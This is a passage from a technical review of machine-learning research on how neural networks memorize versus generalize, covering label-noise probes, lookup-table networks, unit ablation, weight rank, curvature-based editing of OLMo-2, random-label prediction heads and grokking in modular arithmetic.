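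They then built starting weights for a network with three convolutional layers directly from the images, without training on random labels. After 1,000 steps on real labels, the network reached 68% training accuracy and 56% test accuracy, compared with 58% and 53% from ordinary starting weights. This matched the performance of a network whose three layers came from random-label training.

Pretraining could also make VGG16 learn the second set of images more slowly than from scratch, as happened with a different scale of starting weights and a different number of random classes. Maennel and colleagues traced this to the later layers, where many units had become specialized and responded to few new images. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for an image also passes back no gradient for it, so a unit that is off for nearly all images may never recover. This leaves the network with less capacity for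 the new task, and making it wider reduced the problem. Such slowdowns were rare in their experiments. However, in both VGG16 examples the pretrained network ended with lower test accuracy on real labels than the one trained from scratch, even when it had learned faster.

### Probes that do better than the network

When only some labels are wrong, a network can contain more correct structure than its answers show. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) trained networks on partly corrupted labels until the networks fitted those labels almost perfectly or had completed 500 passes through the training data. They then used a probe, a simple classifier that takes one layer's outputs as its input.

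To build the probe, they grouped the training images by the same corrupted labels the network was trained on. For each label, they collected a layer's outputs and found the directions that account for 99% of their variation. These directions define a subspace, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a line or plane through the origin. For a new image, the probe picks the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with the layer's output.

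On MNIST with 80% corruption, an MLP classified 34% of new digits correctly, while the probe on its later layers classified more than 80% correctly. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, a convolutional network got 25% right and the probe about 75%. The probe beat the network on at least one layer in every combination of network, dataset and corruption level from 20% to 80%, except for ResNet-18 at 20%. Some gains were small. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 20% corruption, the probe on the best layer improved accuracy by only about 2% in relative terms.

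Corrupted labels can produce such good answers because the correct class is still the most common one. At 80% corruption, about 28% of the MNIST images labeled "3" really are threes, and each of the other nine digits makes up about 8%. A method that summarizes the whole group can detect that threes are the most common, while a network that fits every label also has to fit the errors.

A probe's success alone doesn't prove that the network learned the structure. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026) reports that the probe is already well above chance on networks with random, untrained weights. In some early layers of ResNet-18 with heavily corrupted labels, the probe's accuracy before any training was higher than the network's own accuracy at any point in training. However, Ketha and Ramaswamy also found that the probe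 often did better on the later layers than on the raw images, which suggests that training had made the correct classes easier to separate.

The 2026 paper provides better evidence by tracking the probe's accuracy through training. In most of the networks, the probe's accuracy and the network's rose together at first. After the early peak, the network's accuracy on new images fell sharply as it fitted the wrong labels. The probe's accuracy on the best layers fell less and then leveled off, which means the network kept much of what it had learned before memorizing the labels.

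Ketha and Ramaswamy also built a simpler probe that represents each class by a single direction. This let them insert the probe into the network by replacing the last layer's weights with these directions and setting its biases (the constants added to each score) to zero. In most cases the network then classified new images better without further training. The information was therefore available to the last layer, but its trained weights and biases made poor use of it. ResNet-18 was again the main exception, and the edit made it worse at lower corruption levels.

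A third probe, trained in the usual way to minimize cross-entropy loss on the corrupted labels, often did worse than the other two. On some layers, its accuracy fell along with the network's. Ketha and Ramaswamy suspect this is because the probe, like the network, is trained to fit the wrong labels.

Purely random labels contain no information about the true classes. In the 2025 paper, Ketha and Ramaswamy used the true labels to build probes on networks trained with 100% label corruption. The probes reached 95% accuracy on MNIST and 69% on Fashion-MNIST. Fitting random labels had therefore not destroyed the differences between digits. But the MNIST result doesn't mean the network had discovered the ten classes, because simple methods that compare raw pixels do just as well when they have the true labels. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the probe on AlexNet reached only 4%, compared with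 1% for guessing.

### Networks made of lookup tables

The lookup-table comparison also assumes that tables can't generalize. In *Learning and Memorization*, Chatterjee (2018) tested this by building networks entirely out of small lookup tables. The task was to tell the MNIST digits 0–4 from 5–9, with every pixel either black or white. A single table for whole images would need 2⁷⁸⁴ rows, nearly all of them empty.

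Each small table receives k inputs, so it has 2ᵏ rows, one for every pattern of zeros and ones. Each row records how many training images with that pattern belong to each class, and the table outputs the more common class, breaking ties at random. If a pattern occurs in 40 images of high digits and 25 of low ones, the table outputs "high". Tables in the first layer take their inputs from randomly chosen pixels, and those in later layers take them from randomly chosen tables in the layer before. Chatterjee used five layers of 1,024 tables and one final table. The method uses no gradient descent or other search for a better solution.

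These are the accuracies, in percent, on the true labels and on randomly shuffled ones:

| Inputs per table (k) | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 | 81 | 53 | 54 |
| 8 | 89 | 87 | 60 | 51 |
| 12 | 99 | 90 | 82 | 51 |
| 14 | 100 | 83 | 92 | 51 |
| 16 | 100 | 66 | 98 | 52 |

With 12 inputs per table, the network of lookup tables fit most of the random labels. When trained on the true labels, it classified 90% of new digits correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues found the same combination in neural networks. On the true labels, a convolutional network reached 98% and a nearest-neighbor classifier 97%. On a similar two-class version of CIFAR-10, the lookup tables and nearest-neighbor classification both reached 63%, and a convolutional network reached 71%.

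The size of the tables helps explain why they generalize. With 8 inputs, a table has 256 rows for 60,000 training images, or about 234 images per row on average, so a new image will usually match a row that summarizes many training images. With 16 inputs, a table has 65,536 rows, or fewer than one training image per row on average, and test accuracy drops to 66%.

It is fair to say that tables with 8 inputs don't really memorize, because they keep counts of shared patterns instead of whole images, and they don't fit all the training labels. With 14 inputs, however, the network's training accuracy rounds to 100%, and it still classifies 83% of new digits correctly. Storing patterns with their most common answers can therefore produce both a near-perfect fit and useful answers on new inputs, as long as the patterns are small enough to recur.

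Chatterjee also found that random labels were harder for the tables to fit than true ones. The tables needed 12 inputs each to reach 82% training accuracy on random labels, but only 4 to reach 81% on true labels. Arpit and colleagues had treated this kind of difference as a sign that neural networks don't simply memorize real data. But it also appears in a system that works only by storing and counting, so it can't by itself rule out that a neural network is memorizing.

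## Measurements inside the network that separate the two solutions

To find more direct evidence of memorization, several research groups have examined trained networks for differences in their units, layers or weights.

### Switching off units

In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) used ablation, switching off parts of a network to see what depends on them. They set the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero for every input, adding one unit at a time until none were left, and recorded the training accuracy along the way. In convolutional networks they switched off whole feature maps, each the output of one pattern detector at every position in the image.

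The researchers expected memorizing networks to be more fragile when units were disabled. Storing an arbitrary label for every image should take up more of a network than storing a rule, so a unit picked at random is more likely to matter. Results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet matched this expectation. All the networks started near 100% training accuracy, and those trained on corrupted labels lost accuracy faster as units were disabled, although more corruption did not always mean a faster loss. Adding random noise to all the units at once gave a similar result on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

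The area under the curve summarizes it in one number. Suppose one network has a training accuracy of 100, 98, 90, 50 and 10% with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of its units off, and another has 100, 60, 25, 12 and 10% at the same points. Joining the points with straight lines gives areas of 0.73 and 0.38.

A network can fit corrupted labels only by memorizing them, so Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 with the true labels. The networks differed only in their starting weights, the order of the examples and the learning rate. The five with the smallest generalization error withstood ablation better than the five with the largest.

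The paper's best-known figure is a rank correlation of 0.914 between the area and test accuracy, where 1 would mean that both measures put the networks in the same order. It comes from a separate set of 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size. The researchers also repeatedly drew 48 of the 96 settings at random and picked the one with the largest area. That setting had the highest test accuracy of the 48 only 13% of the time, but it was among the top five 83% of the time. On average, its accuracy was about one point below the best, which is impressive for a method that needs no test images. However, the learning rate may affect fragility and test accuracy separately, which would produce some correlation even if neither depended on the other.

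Training methods also change the curve of accuracy against the share of units switched off. Networks trained with dropout on random MNIST labels kept their accuracy until that share passed the dropout rate, after which accuracy fell quickly. Morcos and colleagues suggest that such a network can copy stored information into just enough units to withstand dropout. Batch normalization made networks trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels much more robust to losing units. The area under the curve therefore can't identify a memorizing network by itself, and is only useful for comparing networks of the same design trained in much the same way.

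Checking which units respond mainly to one class was less useful. In the CIFAR-10 networks, switching off such units tended to have less effect than switching off others (a correlation of −0.428), and in the MNIST networks there was hardly any relation (0.095).

### Which layers hold the wrong labels

Ablation in random order evaluates the network as a whole. Stephenson and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 with some of the labels randomized, then examined each layer's outputs to find out which layers memorize.

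A layer turns every image into a point, and the points for one class form a cloud. Manifold capacity measures how easily flat boundaries can separate such clouds. It is

capacity = P/N

where N is the number of dimensions and P is the largest number of clouds for which most ways of dividing them into two groups still have a flat boundary between the groups. Stephenson and colleagues measured it for the randomly labeled images twice, grouping them once by the labels used in training and once by their true classes.

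When test accuracy peaked, the true classes were easier to separate in deeper layers, even for images the network was being trained to mislabel. Groups based on the random labels had a capacity near 0.04, the theoretical minimum for clouds of 50 points. By the end of training, capacity in the later layers had risen sharply for the random labels and fallen for the true classes, while the early layers still grouped images mostly by true class.

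Stephenson and colleagues restored one layer of the finished network to its weights from an earlier pass through the data. Restoring only the last convolutional layer brought test accuracy to more than 90% of the best value reached with early stopping. The three layers after it kept their final weights.

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, dispute that memorization happens in the last layers. They gave 10% of the training images a wrong label and trained two residual networks and a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They then restored one layer at a time to its weights from earlier in training and checked whether the network still returned the wrong labels it had memorized. Restoring the final layers made little difference, even when the weights came from a time when the network had fitted fewer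 than 20% of the wrong labels. The layers that mattered varied between architectures and resembled those that mattered for correctly labeled images.

Their retraining experiment gives stronger evidence. They reset one layer of a small residual network to its starting weights, froze the others, and retrained that layer on correctly labeled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly 100% of the mislabeled images their assigned wrong labels, even though the layer had been retrained without those images. The other layers must have held enough information to produce the wrong labels.

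The two groups' findings conflict less than they seem to, because they relied on different outcomes. Stephenson and colleagues based their claim on improved accuracy on new images, while Maini and colleagues based theirs on whether the network still reproduced the wrong training labels. Restoring a late layer could improve accuracy on new images while the other layers still store the wrong labels. The retraining experiment also doesn't show that late layers store nothing, since a label stored in two layers would survive the loss of either one. The two studies also used different networks, datasets and lengths of training.

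For each training image, Maini and colleagues then switched off the most important units one at a time until the network's answer changed. Mislabeled images needed about a third as many units switched off as correctly labeled ones, often only around five, and these were scattered over several layers. This doesn't quite prove that the label is stored in those few units. Much of the network may still favor the true class of a mislabeled image, so the wrong label may win by a small margin that any disturbance could overturn.

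The gradients are evidence of such a conflict. While the network was fitting the wrong labels, the mislabeled 10% of the images contributed about as much to the gradient as the other 90%, and in nearly the opposite direction. Stephenson and colleagues found that randomly labeled images contribute very little near the start of training. The two findings are compatible because a correctly labeled image contributes less once the network has fitted it.

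Example-tied dropout, a method from Maini and colleagues, confines memorization to chosen units. Most units work as usual, but a small set of "memorization" units is active only for particular training examples. Switching off that set after training lowered accuracy on the mislabeled images from 100% to 0.1% on MNIST and from 99% to 3% on CIFAR-10, with little effect on correctly labeled ones. The correctly labeled images that the network then misclassified were atypical or ambiguous, which suggests that it had memorized those too. This separation depends on the method, because nothing in ordinary training pushes memorization into one set of units.

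### The rank of the weights

Another measurement is the number of directions a layer uses. Any weight matrix is a sum of parts, each of which responds to one input direction and produces one output direction. The strength of each part is called its singular value, and the rank of the matrix is the number of parts with a singular value above zero.

Few singular values in a trained network are exactly zero, so researchers often use an effective rank. One version scales the singular values to add up to 1 and calculates

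effective rank = exp(−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …))

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. Values of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give about 2, because the largest value makes up 80% of the total.

Yunis's doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), which includes work first published with colleagues in 2024, compared networks trained on true and random labels. The inner layers had low rank with true labels and much higher rank with random labels. This fits the idea that a network can represent a pattern shared by many images using a few directions, but needs many directions to fit arbitrary labels. Yunis also tracked whether the strongest output directions of one layer matched the strongest input directions of the next. With random labels, this alignment appeared during training and then disappeared.

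If memorizing requires a high rank, keeping the rank low should hinder it. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) tests this by penalizing the sum of the singular values, where ordinary weight decay penalizes the sum of their squares. A matrix with singular values 3 and 4 has the same sum of squares as one with 5 and 0, so ordinary weight decay penalizes them equally. Their plain sums are 7 and 5, so the new penalty is smaller for the second matrix, which has the lower rank. On MNIST with 60% of the labels replaced at random, the new penalty gave an accuracy 17.78 percentage points higher than ordinary weight decay, and the network memorized fewer of the corrupted labels. With BERT, a language model, the gain was at most 4.59 points. The result supports a link between rank and memorization, although the new penalty also shrinks the weights, which may account for part of the gain.

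### Sharp for one example, flat on average

If the loss curvature in some direction is c, a small step of length t from a minimum in that direction raises the loss by about ½ct². Earlier work found that the loss on a memorized example tends to be sharply curved. When a network has stored an exact answer, small changes to the relevant weights can destroy that answer.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, point out that the directions used for memorizing are sharp for individual examples but become flat when the loss is averaged over many examples. Suppose there are 100 training examples. Along one shared direction, the loss of every example has a curvature of 1. Each example also has a private direction, used to memorize it, along which its own loss has a curvature of 10 and the other 99 losses don't change. The training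 loss is the average of all 100, so its curvature is still 1 along the shared direction but only 10/100 = 0.1 along each private direction.

Averaging dilutes the private directions. Merullo and colleagues write that these directions "largely cancel in the average", but the curvature they estimate is never negative, so it can't cancel.

Their method, K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), estimates the average curvature for one weight matrix W at a time. Let a be the numbers entering the matrix and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the numbers leaving it. A step of size t in W along the simple part uvᵀ changes the output by t × (v·a) × u. The average curvature in that direction is roughly the average of (g·u)² × (v·a)². K-FAC treats the two factors as independent, so it needs only two smaller matrices:

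curvature of W ≈ G ⊗ A, with G = average of ggᵀ and A = average of aaᵀ

The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of one matrix multiplies every entry of the other. If uᵢ is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λᵢ, and vⱼ an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μⱼ, the curvature along uᵢvⱼᵀ is λᵢμⱼ. The weight matrix itself splits into the same parts:

W = sum over all i and j of Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

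The edit keeps the parts with the highest curvature until their curvatures add up to a chosen share of the total, and sets the rest to zero. If G has eigenvalues of 4 and 1 and A has eigenvalues of 3 and 1, multiplying them gives four curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, totaling 20. Keeping 75% requires at least 15, so the edit keeps the parts with curvatures 12 and 4 and removes the other two. It doesn't require a list of memorized examples, and the labels in the gradient calculation come from the network's own predictions.

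### Removing the flat directions

Merullo and colleagues first tried this on a vision transformer with 86 million weights, trained on ImageNet with 10% of the labels randomized. Before the edit, the network returned the assigned random label for 81.6% of those images and the true label for 10.5%. They edited the first and last layers, keeping 75% of the curvature. The network then returned the random label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. A network trained without label noise reached 77.2%, so the edit closed a little under half of the gap.

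So the network could already recognize most of these images, and the removed parts had been overriding the correct answer. Ketha and Ramaswamy's probes had suggested the same, but here the network itself gives better answers once those parts are removed, without further training.

The second test used OLMo-2 7B, a language model with about seven billion weights and openly available training data. Language models predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Merullo and colleagues collected passages from the training data and famous historical quotes that the model could continue word for word. They edited three of the model's later layers, keeping 60% of the curvature. They compared this edit with BalancedSubnet, which learns from examples of memorized text which weights to switch off, and with an edit that removes the parts with the smallest singular values. Perplexity is e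 raised to the average loss per token on ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Edit | Training passages recited exactly (%) | Quotes recited exactly (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.59 |
| Smallest singular values removed | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.49 |
| Lowest curvature removed | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.84 |

The quotes column is more informative because BalancedSubnet had trained on other passages from the first collection. On the quotes, the curvature edit did far better than BalancedSubnet but barely better than removing small singular values, which doesn't use curvature. Measuring curvature therefore gave only a small advantage in this model. The advantage was clearer in a version with one billion weights, where the curvature edit left 27.7% of the quotes memorized and the singular-value edit left 39.6%. It was also clearer in the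 vision transformer, where the curvature edit recovered the true label for 66.5% of the images and the singular-value edit for 58.9%. Merullo and colleagues also used memorized text to choose which layers to edit, so the full procedure did rely on memorized examples.

### What else the edit damaged

An edit that removed only memorized text would leave other abilities alone. These are the shares of its original accuracy that OLMo-2 7B kept on different kinds of task:

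| Task | Accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99 |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86 |
| Arithmetic | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16 |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the sum as 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on common kinds of facts, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on company chief executives, among the rarest kinds, dropped by 78%.

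The damage to factual recall is easy to explain, because knowing who runs a company is a kind of memorization. The damage to arithmetic is harder to interpret, because the model may have memorized many sums or may calculate them by a procedure that depends on a few precise directions. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

Average curvature reflects how many examples depend on a direction and how strongly, so it can't distinguish a rarely used rule from memorized answers. In the toy example, if a rule applies to only two of the 100 examples, with a curvature of 1 for each, its average curvature is 0.02, which is lower than that of the memorized answers. The robustness of logical reasoning is good evidence that those tasks rely on widely shared parts of the model, but the loss of arithmetic is much weaker evidence that the model had memorized it.

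### Random labels on the side

The measurements so far compare separate networks, or examples that the experimenters treated differently. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) instead gives every image two labels, its true class and a random one. The network trains on the true classes as usual. A separate layer, the head, is trained to predict the random labels from the network's internal outputs. This training changes only the head's weights, so the measurement doesn't affect the network.

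Becker and colleagues attached a head for predicting random labels to a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. With 100,000 different random labels, the head eventually predicted about 70% of them correctly. It failed when they attached it to a network with untrained weights and trained only the head, so it depends on something the network acquires while learning the true classes. Heads on the first layer scored close to zero, and heads on deeper layers scored higher.

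Becker and colleagues treat the score as a measure of memorization. Across networks of different widths, it closely followed how well the whole network could fit random labels. Dropout, weight decay and other regularizers that reduced the fitting of wrong labels also lowered the score.

Even so, the score seems to measure how easily the head can tell images apart, which isn't quite the same thing. In the four-bit example, a network could pass the whole string to its last layer but use only the first bit to answer. A large enough head on that layer could still learn any labels for the strings. The size of the head matters in real networks too. With only ten random labels, a head with an added hidden layer recovered many more of them as that layer grew.

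Across CIFAR-100 images, the head's score had a correlation of only 0.08 with Feldman's measure, which is how much including an example in training changes the chance of getting it right. Repeated measurements of the head's score agreed well with each other (about 0.9). Becker and colleagues reply that Feldman's measure really concerns generalization, because an image with a close duplicate in the training set scores low even if the network memorizes both. The objection is fair, but this report defines a memorizing network as one that fits labels it could not have predicted from other examples, and Feldman's measure matches that definition much better than the head's score does.

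The heads are more convincing as a way to intervene in training. Becker and colleagues penalized the network whenever the head succeeded. On ImageNet, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5%, and with 10% label noise, the network fit fewer wrong labels while its accuracy on correctly labeled images stayed high. The penalty lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has far fewer images per class. In a version of ImageNet with some rare classes, the penalized network failed to learn classes with fewer than about 80 training images. Remembering individual images appears to help when a class has so few examples, perhaps because a new image may resemble one of them.

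Penalizing only the last layer also made the random labels easier to predict from layers 2 to 6. In a language model trained to classify questions, the score peaked in layer 7 of 12 without any penalty. This is another reason to doubt that memorization has a fixed place in a network.

### Same function, different measurement

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that curvature can change while the function stays exactly the same. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 10 makes its output ten times as large, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels this. In general, the weights of two successive layers can change from

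(θ₁, θ₂) to (αθ₁, θ₂/α)

for any positive α without altering a single answer.

Suppose a network with two weights computes w₂ × max(w₁x, 0) and has one training example, with input 1 and label 1. With squared error and positive weights, the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)². At its minimum, the curvature is 2w₂² along w₁ and 2w₁² along w₂. Both curvatures are 2 when the weights are both 1, but they are 0.02 and 200 when w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.1. The second network computes the same function but is a hundred times as sharp along w₂. Dinh and colleagues prove that almost any minimum of such a network has arbitrarily sharp equivalents. Flatness can also be defined as the volume of the surrounding region with nearly the same loss, but this volume is infinite for every minimum and so can't distinguish between them.

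This means raw sharpness can't be treated as a property of the function. Zhang and colleagues' linear models support the same conclusion, since their good and bad solutions had equal curvature. Sharpness may still be useful for comparing networks as they come out of training, because SGD doesn't rescale layers by arbitrary factors. Some other measures are unaffected by rescaling. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tests several of these on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned transformers. In multiple cases, the sharper solutions did better on data that differed from the training data.

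This objection applies less to the curvature edit. Rescaling a whole ReLU layer multiplies all the curvatures within a weight matrix by the same factor, so the edit would still remove the same parts. However, rescaling individual units could change which parts the edit removes, and it also changes the effective rank. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has an effective rank of 2, and multiplying one unit's incoming weights by 8 lowers it to about 1.4.

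Rescaling has no effect on ablation to zero, because a unit that is off contributes nothing at any scale. Replacing each unit with 100 copies, each with a hundredth of the original outgoing weight, does affect ablation, even though the network still computes the same function. Switching off half the units at random now weakens every contribution by about half instead of deleting half of the contributions, so accuracy should hold up until a much larger fraction of the units is off.

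### Do the measures work on other networks?

Researchers have proposed many other measures meant to predict how well a network generalizes, usually after testing them on a few models. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying the training settings. Some surprisingly failed to predict generalization, while others looked promising.

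*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) argues that averages like those Jiang and colleagues used hide important failures. It compares 24 measures across many combinations of data and training settings, making 1.6 million comparisons. For each measure, there was at least one combination in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. A measure that is right in nine situations and always wrong in the tenth has a good average, but it can't be tracking the cause of good generalization in all ten. Several measures held up in 90% of the situations when the data was limited to SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Morcos and colleagues' correlation of 0.914 comes from one network design on one dataset, which is too little evidence to tell whether ablation would do any better.

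Experimenters corrupt labels deliberately so that they know which examples the network has had to memorize. But a wrong label also contradicts what the network has learned from similar images, whereas a rare, correctly labeled photograph may not contradict anything. The opposing gradients and the small number of decisive units that Maini and colleagues found might therefore reflect this contradiction more than memorization. The passages that OLMo-2 reproduced don't have this problem, because nobody had planted them.

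Morcos and colleagues' 200 networks avoid this problem as well, because all of them were trained on the true labels. But the only evidence of which networks had memorized more was how well they did on new images, which a developer with a test set can check directly. An internal measurement would be most valuable for distinguishing two networks that do equally well on the test set but compute their answers differently. To validate such a measurement, researchers need networks whose computation they already know.

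## Small arithmetic tasks where the solution can be read from the weights

Researchers can work out in full how a network trained on modular addition, the task Liu and Lu used, computes its answers. Clock arithmetic is addition modulo 12, so 5 + 9 gives 2. Modulo 113 there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so researchers can test a network on every question left out of training. They also know the rule in advance, and a stored table of answers can fit the training set as well as the rule does.

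### Generalization long after a perfect fit

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on tables of this kind. The networks again received the numbers as unrelated symbols, so learning the task meant working out the table's missing entries from the others, as in a Sudoku puzzle. In one run, a network trained on half of the 9,312 questions in division modulo 97. Its training accuracy was close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps, but its test accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to come close to perfect. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalization "grokking".

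Someone who stopped that run at step 10,000 would have had a network that scored like one trained on random labels.

The delay was longest when the training set was barely large enough. With more data, training and test accuracy rose almost together. On a task that combines rearrangements of five objects, the median time to generalize grew by 40–50% with each percentage point removed as the training set shrank from 30% to 25% of the data. Over all five points, the time grew by a factor of five to eight.

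For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never generalized within the allotted training steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. Power and colleagues remark that the data is "effectively random" to such a network, although a short formula produces every label. Chance-level test accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the labels follow no rule.

### Addition as rotation

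Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible input pairs, and it generalized after about 10,000 steps.

The network turns each number into an angle, as a clock does. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 5 is at 150° and 9 is at 270°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are −0.866 and 0.5 for 5, and 0 and −1 for 9. It then combines them with two standard identities:

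cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = (−0.866 × 0) − (0.5 × −1) = 0.5

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (0.5 × 0) + (−0.866 × −1) = 0.866

These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the position of 2 on the clock, and 2 is the right answer. To read it off, the network gives every possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle of one step, here 30°. The score is 1 for the answer 2, 0.866 for 1 and 3, and −1 for 8, on the opposite side.

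The right answer scores only 0.134 higher than the next-best answers, and with 113 positions on the circle the gap would be about 0.0015. The network widens the gap by using several circles with different step sizes and adding up the scores. Suppose a second clock moves 150° per hour instead of 30°. It also gives the answer 2 a score of 1, but it gives 1 and 3 a score of −0.866. Over both clocks, the answer 2 has a total score of 2, and the next-best answers, now 0 and 4, have a total of 1. The trained transformer used five circles, in which adding 1 moves the angle by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps of 1/113 of a turn. Nanda and colleagues call these its key frequencies.

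They tested this description by replacing 433 of the 512 hidden units with the formulas it implies, and the loss rose by only 3%. The map from hidden units to scores uses ten main directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, which is consistent with the low rank of networks trained on true labels. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, and removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

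This is far better evidence about a network's computation than a single score for sharpness or rank. But it took a lot of manual work on one very small network, as Nanda and colleagues acknowledge.

### What changed while the training loss stayed flat

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the rule, they could measure it separately from the memorized answers. They computed the restricted loss by keeping only the key frequencies in the network's scores, so it is low when the rule works well by itself. They computed the excluded loss on the training set after removing only the key frequencies, so it is low when the network can answer the training questions without the rule.

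| Steps | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls | Falls | High | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall | Flat |
| 9,400–14,000 | Low | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

For 8,000 steps, the training loss and test loss stayed flat while the network gradually switched from memorized answers to the rule. During that time it contained both. The network suddenly improved on new questions only in the last phase, which Nanda and colleagues call cleanup, when weight decay removed the rest of the memorized solution. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to "noise" from the memorized solution, which drowns out the rule on new questions.

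To see how this can happen, suppose the rule adds r to the score of the right answer on every question. The memorized part adds m to the right answer on training questions, but to a wrong answer on new ones. During training, m falls from 8 to 4 while r rises from 2 to 6. On training questions, the right answer's lead is m + r, which stays at 10, so the loss stays at 0.005. On a new question, the right answer starts 6 points behind the wrong one and ends 2 points ahead. Test accuracy jumps when r first exceeds m, even though r grows steadily.

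Both measures can be computed only after training, because the researchers took the key frequencies from the finished network. The two solutions may also not be fully separate. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyzes two-layer networks and finds that the early, memorizing solution is already a distorted version of the periodic one. Weight decay then removes the frequencies that the final solution doesn't need.

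### Why weight decay might favor the rule

A flat training loss gives a network no obvious reason to replace one solution with another. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the reason lies in the penalty for large weights. With weight decay, training lowers the sum

training loss + α × ½ × (sum of the squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Varma and colleagues call one solution more efficient than another if it produces equally large scores with smaller weights. A stored table needs more weight for every example it has to hold, while the rule already covers new examples and needs no more.

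Suppose both solutions have a training loss of 0.005 and α is 0.0001. The rule has a sum of squared weights of 100, whatever the size of the training set, and the table needs 0.1 per example. (These numbers are invented, and the table's weights need not grow in proportion.) The totals are then:

| Training examples | Rule | Stored table |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0100 | 0.0075 |
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
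| 3,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 |

The table has a smaller penalty than the rule below 1,000 examples and a larger one above. Varma and colleagues call the crossing point the critical dataset size. Doubling α doubles both penalties, so the crossing point does not change. Grokking also requires the network to learn the rule more slowly than the table. Otherwise the rule would dominate from the start and there would be no delay.

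Varma and colleagues drew four predictions from this account and tested them, mostly on addition modulo 113.

"Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency" predicts that memorization requires larger weights as the training set grows, while using the rule does not. To test this, the researchers trained networks on random labels, as Zhang and colleagues had, so that the networks could only memorize. These networks did need larger weights on larger training sets to produce the same scores, unlike networks that relied on the rule. However, the results varied a lot with the starting weights, and the most efficient memorizing networks needed smaller weights than the networks that used the rule. The comparison also assumes that memorizing true answers takes weights as large as memorizing random ones.

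Two of the predictions concern "ungrokking". Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned the rule and continued training them on a small subset of the same questions, all of which the networks already answered correctly. Yet when the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero, as the theory predicts if the table now needs smaller weights than the rule. As they had also predicted, that size was the same whatever the strength of the weight decay. This is the most convincing of the tests, because few other explanations of grokking would predict it.

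The last, less firm prediction was that near the critical dataset size, a network might settle on a mixture of rule and table and get only some new questions right. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, at least six ended this way, one of them with a test accuracy of 83%. Other runs stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of steps before they generalized fully.

### Grokking without weight decay

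Varma and colleagues admit that grokking also happens without weight decay, which is the biggest gap in this account. The best-known example, Power and colleagues' division run, used no weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has some other tendency that favors the rule in the same way, which would make the theory incomplete but not wrong.

Some later researchers are more critical. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grokked modular arithmetic without weight decay while their weights kept growing, and presents them as counterexamples. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites similar findings by Kumar and colleagues on modular addition and by Golechha on handwritten digits.

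These results refute the claim that the weights must shrink before a network can generalize. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the rule needs less weight than the table to produce the same scores. Without a penalty, cross-entropy loss keeps pushing the scores up, so the weights can grow during training even if that claim is true.

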